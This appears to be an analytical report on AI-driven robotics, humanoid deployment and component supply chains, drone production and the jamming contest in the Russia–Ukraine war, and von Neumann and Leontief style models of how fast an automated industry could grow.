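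The fastest recent progress came from general language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, now lead an index of robot-control software, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Across five sets of tasks, the share of tasks that the best model completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in the three months to November, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the whole previous year. Playground, which tests robot software for developers, attributes the recent jump to the two language models.

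Playground's headline claim is that relative capability rose more than ninefold in those three months. This is a rise in odds, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. A model whose odds of beating a rival go from even to nine to one wins 90 per cent of comparisons instead of 50 per cent. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

If general models stay ahead, America's lead in them will carry over to robots more directly than it would if every robot needed its own software. Running these models may be expensive, though. Playground projects that, if progress continues at its recent pace, within a year the best system could complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test for about $12 each. At that price, a robot would be cheaper than an employee who costs $30 an hour only on tasks that take the employee more than 24 minutes.

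### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots have done a little real factory work. Figure says that its robots spent about 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in more than 1,250 hours of running time. That is about 72 parts an hour, and a full-time employee would work the same number of hours in about seven months. In November 2025 Agility Robotics, another American company, announced that its Digit humanoids had moved over 100,000 storage crates at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The commercial work there began in mid-2024, so the robots averaged fewer than 300 crates per working day. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither total shows how many workers the robots replaced.

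In March 2025 a group of UBTech humanoids lifted boxes, assembled car parts and checked quality at a factory of Zeekr, a Chinese electric-car brand. Carnegie (2025) describes them as the first publicly known humanoids to work as a coordinated team. But in 2026 Zeekr's owner, Geely, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line".

Robots seem to do better in simpler settings. The Chinese company Galbot has put robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities, where they pick medicines from shelves. The robots have a head, arms and torso but move on wheels, so they do not need to balance on two legs. Picking each item takes about a minute, and Galbot claims a success rate above 95 per cent, with most failures caused by trouble gripping an item. The company has not compared the robots' speed with that of people.

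The results were worse at a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, southern China, which Reuters visited in April 2026. The centre had more than 100 humanoids, and about a dozen trainers guided some of them in sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50. One staff member said the robots worked at 20 per cent of a person's speed or output, even on simple tasks, but might catch up in two to three years.

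### Humanoids and industrial arms

At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, more than 700 industrial robots weld, rivet and glue car bodies, and the company says 91 per cent of assembly is automated. Its humanoid robots are still in training for jobs such as fitting nuts. A robot arm bolted to the floor does not have to balance or carry a battery, and it can repeat a movement quickly and precisely for years. But it usually needs parts to arrive in known positions, and engineers have to reprogram it when the product changes.

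A humanoid would avoid these drawbacks only if its software could adapt to new situations. Rajesh Kumar, a scientist at the Indian robot maker Addverb, told Outlook Business that without this ability "the human form factor loses its value".

Better AI could also make ordinary robot arms more flexible, as the T-shirt test shows. Factories buy about 570,000 arms a year, far more than the number of humanoids produced, so the first large gains in physical output may come from arms. If older arms can use the new software, China would gain most, because it had just over two million industrial robots at work in 2024, several times as many as America. Many older arms would first need new cameras, grippers and safety equipment.

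### Whether control or hardware held robots back

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots have lacked control rather than hardware. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement at great expense. With a person in control, even simple machines can do skilled work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are cruder than today's robot hands.

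The recent tests mostly support Binder, because software changes alone brought large gains. Figure raised its success rate from 9 to 56 per cent by adding training data. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model on its robots' attempts and on experts' corrections. On the hardest of its tasks, this more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failures.

Liuzhou is harder to reconcile with his view, because the robots there were slow and awkward even with human intelligence controlling them. A trainer with a headset and hand controllers probably feels little of what the robot touches. Practice and procedures also matter, since 95 per cent of the Beijing base's data passed after its staff had trained for months. The two centres may define a usable recording differently, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between them is due to hardware.

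Binder's split hook example is also less convincing than it looks. Many users have a healthy second hand and can feel some of their grip force through the cable that works the hook. As Binder says, remote manipulators were worth using only where a person could not be present, so they did not have to match a worker's speed or cost.

Robot hardware must also survive long use. Figure found that the forearm was the part of its robots most likely to fail at BMW, because it packed moving joints, cables and heat into a small space. Better software can put less strain on a joint and predict when it will break, but somebody still has to make and fit the replacement. Binder may be right that control was the limiting input until now, but if AI removes that limit, the next one may be the supply of durable robots.

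### Shipments, customers and prices

Companies shipped about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 95 per cent of them made by Chinese companies, according to Bank of America's researchers. MERICS gives a lower count of 12,800 Chinese humanoids, about 90 per cent of the world total. An official at China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that the country expected to build more than 100,000 that year. That would be enough for the example at the start only if the robots could do useful work for 20 hours a day.

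So far, few buyers want humanoid robots for physical work. National and local governments in China account for much of the demand. Reuters found that they spent at least $230 million on humanoids and associated equipment between January and June 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. China has more than 150 humanoid companies and more capacity than customers, so AI cognition is currently its limiting input.

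An average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to MERICS. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that the price would have to fall to 160,000 yuan for a robot to pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that one robot does one person's job. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day at a fifth of human speed does only four hours of human work, or half a shift, so the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan, before counting power, repairs and human help. Unitree's child-sized G1 is already near that price, but a small, cheap robot cannot do every job.

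The case is stronger where wages are higher. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At a fifth of human speed, it would still take only 30 weeks. So slowness would not be a serious obstacle in America if a robot at that price could do a factory job without help.

### Motors, gears and export licences

American companies may struggle to reach such prices without Chinese suppliers. Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025) reports a Bank of America estimate that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost $50,000 to $60,000 if all the major ones came from outside China. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts across the industry at $30,000 to $150,000 per robot. Suppliers will not build dedicated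 production lines until demand grows, but demand will not grow much until parts get cheaper.

The Economist reports that American start-ups find it hard to replace Chinese magnets and servomotors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints. China depends on foreign suppliers too. The German company Schaeffler and the Japanese companies THK and NSK supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, and most leading Chinese makers rely on Nvidia's chips and software. America's allies therefore make some of the parts that America lacks.

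China announced on 30 November 2026 that exporters would need licences for certain legged robots from 29 December. The rules cover four-legged machines that meet any of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kg with batteries or running at 20 km an hour, according to DT Next's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. Finished two-legged humanoids are broadly exempt. Analysts expect little immediate effect on sales, partly because many of the robot dogs Unitree exports are small and light.

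The rules on know-how go further, covering powerful joints made for the controlled robots, and four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology for legged robots in general. The list includes dexterous hands, flexible joints and systems for collecting data and training models, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*. A foreign buyer could still order an ordinary humanoid but might find it harder to get help making one, as under the rare-earth controls of 2025.

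America had already restricted trade from its side. In July 2026 it blocked imports of new models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots on national security grounds. American companies therefore cannot put their better software into the latest Chinese robot bodies in the United States, and will have to build more bodies themselves or with allies.

### How fast production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI, a research institute, divided the yearly supply of each robot component by the number that one robot needs. The result is how many humanoids a year the existing supply could equip if no other industry used that component.

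| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Servomotors | 4,545,000 |

Reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, would run short first. The world makes about three million precise planetary reducers a year, and the robot in the study needs six, so the limit is 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would lower the limit to about 170,000.

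Software can make up for part of this shortage. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers, and many warehouse jobs do not need fingers. A company with better AI could therefore choose a robot with fewer reducers, though its other joints would still need gears.

Reducers do not require the extreme precision of computer chips, so suppliers can expand. On current plans, their output could support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027, reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

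Ten million robots working 20 hours a day at half human speed would supply 12.5 million eight-hour shifts a day, about one for each worker in American manufacturing. Building ten million robots a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. The world's car industry is already much bigger than that.

The calculation is for the whole world, so it does not show what America could build without Chinese parts. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, but two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers would run the expansion. They also leave out robots that help build more robots, which could speed up the expansion after the first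 few waves of production.

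## Drone production in the Russia–Ukraine war

Few robots do useful factory work yet, but small drones have already changed how armies fight. Russia and Ukraine make them in huge numbers and keep revising their software, so the war is the best present-day test of how much quick thinking helps the side with less industry. People have done most of that thinking, so the war is better evidence about fast human design work than about AI.

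Most of these machines are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft with four rotors that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. Both countries also build long-range attack drones, which resemble small airplanes, and interceptors, which bring down other drones.

### Output since 2022

Neither government publishes full production figures. Ukrainian officials often quote totals when asking allies for money, and most estimates for Russia come from Ukrainian intelligence. The 2023 figure in the table is from Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites independent analysts for 2025 and 2026. The other Ukrainian figures are claims or plans. They come from an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an industry body quoted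 in Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*, and the defence ministry, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). For Russia, The Straits Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* gives Vladimir Putin's total for 2024 and Moscow's plan for 2026, as reported by Ukrainian intelligence. A French version of the TechRadar article, *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*, adds a much lower Ukrainian estimate.

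| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 3,000 drones at the time of the invasion (claim, ChinaTalk) | No total |
| 2023 | About 600,000 FPVs (Tollast) | No total |
| 2024 | 1.3 to 1.5 million, if output tripled in 2025 as the industry body claims (Novyny.LIVE) | 1.4 million (Putin's claim, The Straits Times) |
| 2025 | About 4 million, including naval drones (independent estimate, TechRadar) | No total |
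| 2026 | 5 to 6 million (independent estimate, TechRadar); over 7 million (government plan, RBC-Ukraine) | 7.3 million FPVs (plan reported by Ukrainian intelligence, The Straits Times); 1.2 to 1.8 million a year (Ukrainian intelligence estimate, TechRadar) |

The two Ukrainian figures for Russia in 2026 differ by a factor of at least four. One is a plan and the other is an estimate of output, but the gap is so wide that nobody outside the two governments can confidently say which country makes more small drones.

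Some of the highest Ukrainian figures are for capacity, not output. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) quotes the country's security council, and Channel 24's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) quotes an army major who thinks the factories could make 7 million drones but doubts that Ukraine has the money to order them. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is also misleading, because the article reports deliveries to the ministry, which had grown to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 per cent.

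Russia at first bought its long-range drones, called Shaheds, from Iran. The Washington Post's *Inside the Russian effort to build 6,000 attack drones with Iran's help* (2023) described leaked plans for a plant at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, to make 6,000 of them by the summer of 2025. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia has exceeded the output of conventional* (2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of about as many drones for August 2026 alone, made up of about 2,800 Geran-2s, the Russian version of the Shahed, and 3,000 newer drones with jet engines. El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the figure for jet-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, set a target of 30,000 long-range drones for 2025, or 2,500 a month.

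Figures for interceptors are even less reliable. In July 2025, Zelensky called for production of 1,000 a day. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) cites Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, for the claim that Ukraine makes 8 to 9 million FPVs a year and even more bombers and interceptors. That would bring the total above 16 million, about three times what independent analysts expect. Russia also uses interceptors but does not disclose how many it makes.

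### Hidden workshops and a giant plant

More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPVs, according to the country's security council. Assembling the parts into an FPV takes little equipment, so a small firm can enter the business quickly. Small sites are also safer from Russian missiles and drones, which have kept much of Ukraine's production, from ammunition to spools of optical fibre, in what the Kyiv Independent calls "guerrilla workshops".

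Having so many producers close to the front encourages new designs. The defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about 190 a month. But small workshops are worse at making large numbers of identical parts. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anybody can build a motor, but that it is hard to build 10,000 identical ones at a set cost, and that Chinese manufacturers have had 30 years to learn how.

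Long-range drones need engines and moulded bodies, which suit a large plant like Alabuga. The switch to jets gave Russia faster drones, but it suggests that the capacity of such a plant limits how many its owner can make. Russia made about 5,500 long-range drones in March 2026 and 5,800 in August, a rise of only 5 per cent, while jets grew to more than half of the total. According to UNN, Russia probably moved existing capacity from the older model to the new one. The switch was also slow. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the time from experimental jets to mass production at about two and a half years.

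Russia will need more factory capacity to increase output. El Español describes satellite images of about 340 hectares of new construction at Alabuga. Work began in May 2026, and its exact purpose is unknown. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year by 2029, an increase of 78 per cent. This implies current output of 36,000 a year, which matches the estimate for jet drones alone. The increase would be about 40 per cent if measured against all Russian long-range drones.

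### The contest with jamming

In 2022 Ukraine depended heavily on camera drones from DJI, a Chinese company. Russian troops could find the drones' pilots with AeroScope, a DJI device that detected a signal from the drones. DJI said that users could not turn the signal off, but Ukrainian programmers got around this by changing the drones' firmware (their built-in software). According to one account that Tollast cites, programmers modified DJI firmware 40 times in two years.

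Jamming was a bigger problem, because a drone that loses its radio link or satellite navigation often crashes or misses. By May 2023 Russia had roughly one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, and Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to a RUSI report summarised by Forces News. Jamming was a leading cause of these losses. Each side responded with a mix of software and hardware.

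| Answer to jamming or detection | What it required |
|---|---|
| Changed DJI firmware | Software |
| Routes programmed before take-off | Software |
| Radio links on other frequencies | Software, and often new antennas |
| Automated guidance near the target | Software and a small computer in each drone |
| Control through an optical fibre | A spool of fibre for each drone |

The software fixes spread quickly because they cost almost nothing to copy. A change that needed a new antenna could take a foreign supplier months, and slow adaptation could mean losing ground. In one attack near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators using a frequency that Ukrainian jammers could not yet block, and took several villages before the defenders adapted. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, another RUSI study (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), bases its description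 of the attack on a Ukrainian soldier's published account.

Automated guidance lets a drone continue towards its target after losing contact with the pilot. It is the clearest use of AI in this contest, yet only a small percentage of drones had it in late 2025, because training software to recognise targets is difficult. The Economist wrote a year later that AI-powered drones already "saturate the skies" over Ukraine. Either the technology had spread very quickly, or the magazine was counting simpler kinds of automation. Russia also uses AI, testing available tools in combat and then scaling up those that work, according to a report by CSIS, an American think tank, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

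A drone controlled through a fibre needs no radio link, so radio jamming does not affect its control. A software change could not have given an ordinary drone this protection. Fibre then became scarce, and Ukrainians trying to buy it in China reported that sellers accepted their orders and then sold to Russians who bid more. Russia also has at least one fibre factory. Later countermeasures to jamming therefore used more parts per drone than early ones, so the contest depended more on supply as it went on.

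Failing to adapt can waste a great deal of production. Ukraine's armed forces told RUSI researchers that nearly 70 per cent of GMLRS, American satellite-guided rockets, hit their targets in 2022. The share fell to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024 and often to about 8 per cent in 2025, as Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports. At 8 per cent, Russian jammers and air defences force Ukraine to fire almost nine times as many rockets to hit the same number of targets as in 2022.

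### Chinese parts on both sides

Ukraine imported 99 per cent of its drones as complete systems early in the war and now assembles 99 per cent itself, according to ChinaTalk. It still imports many parts. The American think tank FDD (2025) reports that nearly 97 per cent of Ukrainian producers name China as a primary source. By value, 89 per cent of Ukraine's drone-related imports came from China in the first half of 2024, down from 97 per cent in the first year of the war.

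These parts include motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, the circuit boards that steer the drone. Ukrainian companies now make versions of several of them, but these often contain Chinese materials. Motors wound in Ukraine still need strong magnets containing neodymium, a rare earth. China produces about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and an expert told Tollast that magnets from elsewhere cost ten times as much. Ukrainian flight controllers probably contain processors made in China. Ukraine's Kurbas-256 thermal camera has about 15 per cent as many pixels as the one on a DJI Mavic 3T, though its good sensitivity partly makes up for this.

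In June 2023 China restricted exports of long-range drones weighing over 7 kg. In September 2024 it restricted exports to Russia and Ukraine of parts including flight controllers, motors, frames, radio modules and navigation cameras, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*. Chinese trade has favoured Russia. Over one six-month period, direct drone shipments to Russia were worth 72 times Ukraine's direct purchases from China. Ukraine has bought much of what it needs through other countries, and its output seems to have tripled in the year after the tighter rules. The restrictions did not stop production, although they probably made parts more expensive and deliveries less certain.

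Accounts differ on how far Ukraine has replaced Chinese drone parts. A study by the Snake Island Institute and an industry group found that 95 per cent of the group's members use Ukrainian components, but that figure would include a member whose drones had one Ukrainian part and twenty Chinese ones. Robert Brovdi, a Ukrainian drone commander, claims that import substitution "has already taken place". The Kyiv Post article that quotes him also mentions two Ukrainian companies whose drones contain no Chinese components and which the Pentagon chose to compete for contracts. Ukraine can therefore build drones without Chinese parts, but so far the evidence that it can build thousands of them is much stronger than the evidence that it can build millions.

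Russia also depends on Chinese parts. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* describes an investigation that found Alabuga relies on China for at least 41 components. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concludes that Russia could not keep up its pace without them. Both countries' drone industries are largely the last stage of a production line that begins in China. Ukraine still needed factories, but it found a weapon that Chinese civilian factories could help it make.

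### Drones, shells and soldiers

Ukraine's security council says FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 as a substitute for artillery shells, which were in short supply. Shells require forges and explosives plants that take years to build, while most of a drone consists of parts from the hobby and electronics industries. Economists would call this a choice of technique, since Ukraine adopted a weapon that relied less on specialized factories, which it lacked, and more on parts it could buy.

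Russia had far more shells than Ukraine. Sky News (2024), in *Russia is producing artillery shells around three times faster than Ukraine's Western allies*, reported an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that Russia would make or refurbish about 4.5 million shells that year, compared with about 1.3 million for Europe and the United States together. NATO officials put Russian output at around 3 million. Ukraine claimed to have made 2.5 million rounds in 2024, but that total includes mortar rounds. Russia also had supplies from North Korea. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a Ukrainian report that Russian units were firing 45,000 rounds a day in the summer of 2024. At that rate, 4.5 million shells would last only 100 days, so either Russia drew heavily on stocks and imports, or the reported rate was a brief peak or an exaggeration.

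Drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 per cent to 80 per cent in four years, according to a Reuters report cited in Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026). This does not show whether drones replaced other weapons. For example, if other weapons caused 90 casualties both before and after, a rise in drone casualties from 10 to 360 would bring the drone share to 80 per cent.

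A better test would be whether armies that use more drones fire fewer shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested this with the Lancet, a Russian drone that can circle until it finds a target. They compared weekly records of Lancet strikes and shelling in three sectors over about two and a half years. Shelling was lower in weeks with more Lancet strikes, but the correlations were only about −0.3, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. When they tested which came first, a 10 per cent increase in Lancet strikes was followed three weeks later by about 3 per cent less shelling, with a margin of error running from a 6 per cent fall to a slight rise.

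Even this small effect may not mean that Lancets replaced shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans acknowledge that Russia could have used Lancets where it had already run short of shells. A record of shelling incidents also does not show how many rounds were fired in each. Russia worked hard to make and buy more shells, and it dropped more than 40,000 guided glide bombs in 2024. It probably would not have done so if drones had made heavy firepower unnecessary.

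The two weapons also work together. In 2024 Russian units typically shelled a Ukrainian gun position to pin down the crew, then sent Lancets one after another until one hit. About 1,300 of the 1,800 Lancet strikes recorded that year targeted artillery, which made Russia's guns safer. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes drones mainly as "partners and extenders" of existing weapons.

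Drones look very cost-effective. Some FPVs cost under $500, though that price often excludes the explosive, the labour and the pilot's equipment. Tollast puts the typical success rate at 30 per cent, and a man who fought for Ukraine put it at 43 per cent, with most failures due to jamming. At these rates, a hit with a $500 drone costs roughly $1,200 to $1,700. Bain put the average cost of a shell at $4,000 for Western ones and $1,000 for Russian ones. Most unguided shells miss. In 2022 a journalist saw Russia fire 480 rockets at a single position.

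However, one hit does not always destroy the target. It usually takes more than ten FPVs to destroy a tank, and one heavily protected Russian tank took 60. Even 60 drones at $500 each cost $30,000, far less than the $250,000 price of an Israeli Spike missile that can hit targets out of sight. But comparing drones with shells by cost per hit overstates the drones' advantage, because shells can do things that FPVs do badly, such as keeping soldiers under cover for hours in bad weather.

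Drones seem to have replaced soldiers more in defence than in attack. A few pilots can watch and strike a stretch of front that would once have needed many more troops, which matters to Ukraine because it is short of soldiers. Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of soldiers to a handful because larger groups are easy to spot, but soldiers still have to occupy the ground. Russia has become better at suppressing defenders from a distance but lacks the skilled, mobile troops to exploit the gaps. Drone crews are also scarce. Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts drone crews, destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade.

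### Iteration against volume

One reading of the war is that quick iteration offset Ukraine's smaller industrial base. Russia had more shells, missiles and soldiers, but Ukraine turned hobby parts into weapons within months, kept them working under jamming, and raised output more than sixfold between 2023 and 2025. If Ukraine had kept its early 2022 designs unchanged, many of its later drones would probably have been wasted, as most GMLRS rockets were.

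On the other reading, the value of iteration depended on production volume and the supply of parts. At a hit rate of 30 per cent, perfect software could multiply hits by at most 3.3, which is less than Ukraine gained from making more drones. Russia can also copy Ukraine's improvements. If Ukraine found a change that doubled its hit rate and Russia copied it after four months, Ukraine would gain 20 per cent in hits per drone relative to Russia over a year. A 20 per cent Russian lead in production would cancel that gain. To keep a twofold advantage, Ukraine would have to find an equally good change every four months.

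Each side has quickly copied the other's drones. Russia built its own versions of Ukraine's bomber drones, and according to RBC-Ukraine, a Czech company supplies Ukraine with fibre-optic drones based on captured Russian technology. Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, says that Ukraine used to have the advantage in drones but that Russia has turned the tide. He has an interest in saying this, but the Ukrainian major quoted by Channel 24 also admits that Ukraine lost its lead in 2025.

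The second reading fits the later years better. Iteration mattered most in 2022 and 2023, when it gave Ukraine a supply of weapons it could not otherwise have had. Once both sides had similar drones, each needed to iterate just to keep up, and the supply of parts, pilots and money mattered more. The wartime aircraft plants of the 1940s also gained a lot from better methods, but they could add floor space and workers at the same time.

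The conditions of this war also favoured small drones. Neither air force controls the sky, the front moves slowly, and allies pay for much of Ukraine's production. Most importantly, both sides can buy from China, so the war does not show what a country with better software could do if China cut it off completely. American drones give some reason to doubt that better software would be enough. The Golden Eagle, which Ukraine received in small numbers from 2022, had AI-assisted navigation and strong encryption but cost $14,800, while a DJI drone with a similar thermal camera cost about $5,000. Many Ukrainians preferred the Chinese drones, partly because Western companies were slow to make the changes that soldiers asked for. As of July 2025, the three leading American makers of such drones together produced about 48,000 a year, roughly as many as Ukraine made in four days.

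## Calculations of how fast an automated industry could grow

Ukraine multiplied its drone output by buying parts from existing Chinese factories. A country that could not buy the parts would have to build the factories itself, and it would need workers to build and run them. If robots could do all of this work, factories could make the machines, steel and robots for more factories without waiting for the workforce to grow.

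If inputs are gross complements and the stock of factories grows by 40 per cent a year, the ceilings on output calculated earlier also rise by 40 per cent a year. Scarce physical capital then determines how fast output grows rather than capping it permanently.

### An economy that copies its own machines

Imagine an economy with a single product, which serves as both machine and raw material. After setting aside the materials it uses up, it makes new machines each year worth half of its existing stock. A tenth of the stock wears out each year. If the economy puts everything else into expansion,

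growth rate = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

or 40 per cent a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in about 1.7 years (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.4). If new machines start work only at the end of each year, doubling takes about 2.1 years.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods. AI cognition still affects the rate by changing how much each machine produces. If unlimited intelligence doubled output from the same machines, growth would rise to 90 per cent. Consumption lowers growth. At the original output per machine, if people consumed half of what remained after replacing worn-out machines, growth would be 20 per cent and doubling would take 3.5 years.

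Now suppose the economy also needs steel. Making one machine a year takes one machine and four tonnes of steel, and making that steel takes another 0.6 of a machine. Every 1.6 machines therefore yield one new machine a year, or 62.5 per cent of the stock, so growth after wear is 52.5 per cent. To grow at this rate, the economy has to keep 37.5 per cent of its machines in steelmaking. If it starts with fewer, steel limits growth until it has built more steelworks. If steelmaking needed twice as much equipment, growth would fall to about 35 per cent. A supplier that needs a lot of equipment therefore slows the whole economy's growth but does not stop it.

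### From one good to 398 sectors

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output analysis in the 1930s to track such links between real industries. An input–output table lists how much each industry buys from every other, for example how much electricity, ore and machining aluminium producers buy. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise again.

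In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder combines von Neumann's method with American tables for 2017. The tables divide the economy into 398 sectors. Binder adds official figures on how much equipment industries have, how fast it wears out and how many hours plants run. For every good, he requires that

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

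where g is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and that rate is the von Neumann rate.

Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that every industry otherwise keeps its current techniques. A robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. A server for the AI costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces over a hundred workers. The table shows the results for different ways of running the plants.

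| How plants run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 |
| Full output during present shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 |
| Emergency: day and night, with normal stops | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week without stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 |

These are continuous rates, so output rises by 75 per cent over a full year at 0.56 and by 120 per cent at 0.79. Running machines day and night may wear them out faster, but Binder calculates that this would lower the emergency rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

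The last column also roughly shows the effect of slow robots, because a robot that works at a tenth of human speed costs ten times as much for the same work. The humanoids at Liuzhou, which worked at a fifth of human speed, would therefore slow growth less than one might expect from their speed, but only if they could do every job without help.

Robots and computing have such a small effect because they make up little of what a growing economy needs. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robots make up 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction makes up 19.5 per cent, about four times its present share, and machinery 17 per cent, sixteen times its present share. Once AI can do all the work, extra AI of the same quality adds little, and growth depends mainly on how fast industry can produce buildings and machines.

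Binder then lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59 to account for costlier mining and energy, and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. If people also consume part of the growing output, the rate falls to 0.32, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. Binder finds broadly similar maximum rates for other rich countries. He could not find reliable tables for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

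### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

America could not grow at these rates straight away, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively few machines and metals. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides how much to invest in each sector, while people consume at least as much as they do now and net exports stay the same.

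Binder uses energy output as the main measure of progress, since everything needs energy. Expanding power stations and grids takes a lot of equipment, and energy is already a large industry, so other industries have little spare output to redirect towards it. Machinery and metals are much smaller industries, and their output doubles within months.

| Conditions | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again after |
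|---|---|---|
| Plants run as at present | 4.3 years | another 1.9 years |
| Emergency running | 2.4 years | another 1.4 years |
| Emergency running, half-year building delays, 50 per cent of GDP saved | 4.3 years | another 2.3 years |

The first two rows assume that new plants start producing immediately and that people consume no more than they do today. The third row is more realistic.

Saving more than about 70 per cent of GDP does not speed up the transition. If Americans gave up haircuts and hotel stays, they would free up hairdressers and hotel rooms, but not parts for power stations. The factories that make turbines and machine tools would already be expanding as fast as their equipment allowed. Binder also considers scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts, but this saves a few months at most, because much of the existing stock is housing and most of the rest makes things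 people still need.

The planner's strategy follows from a result called the turnpike theorem. For almost any distant goal, the best plan is to expand the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end, much as a driver might detour to a motorway. A country that wanted as many shells as possible in ten years would therefore begin with steelworks, machine works and power stations, but a country that expected war next year would not have time for this.

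### What a head start is worth

Binder argues that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. By the same reasoning, China's lead over America in manufacturing, 33 to 15, amounts to a short head start. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, America would close the gap in about 16 months if China's output did not grow.

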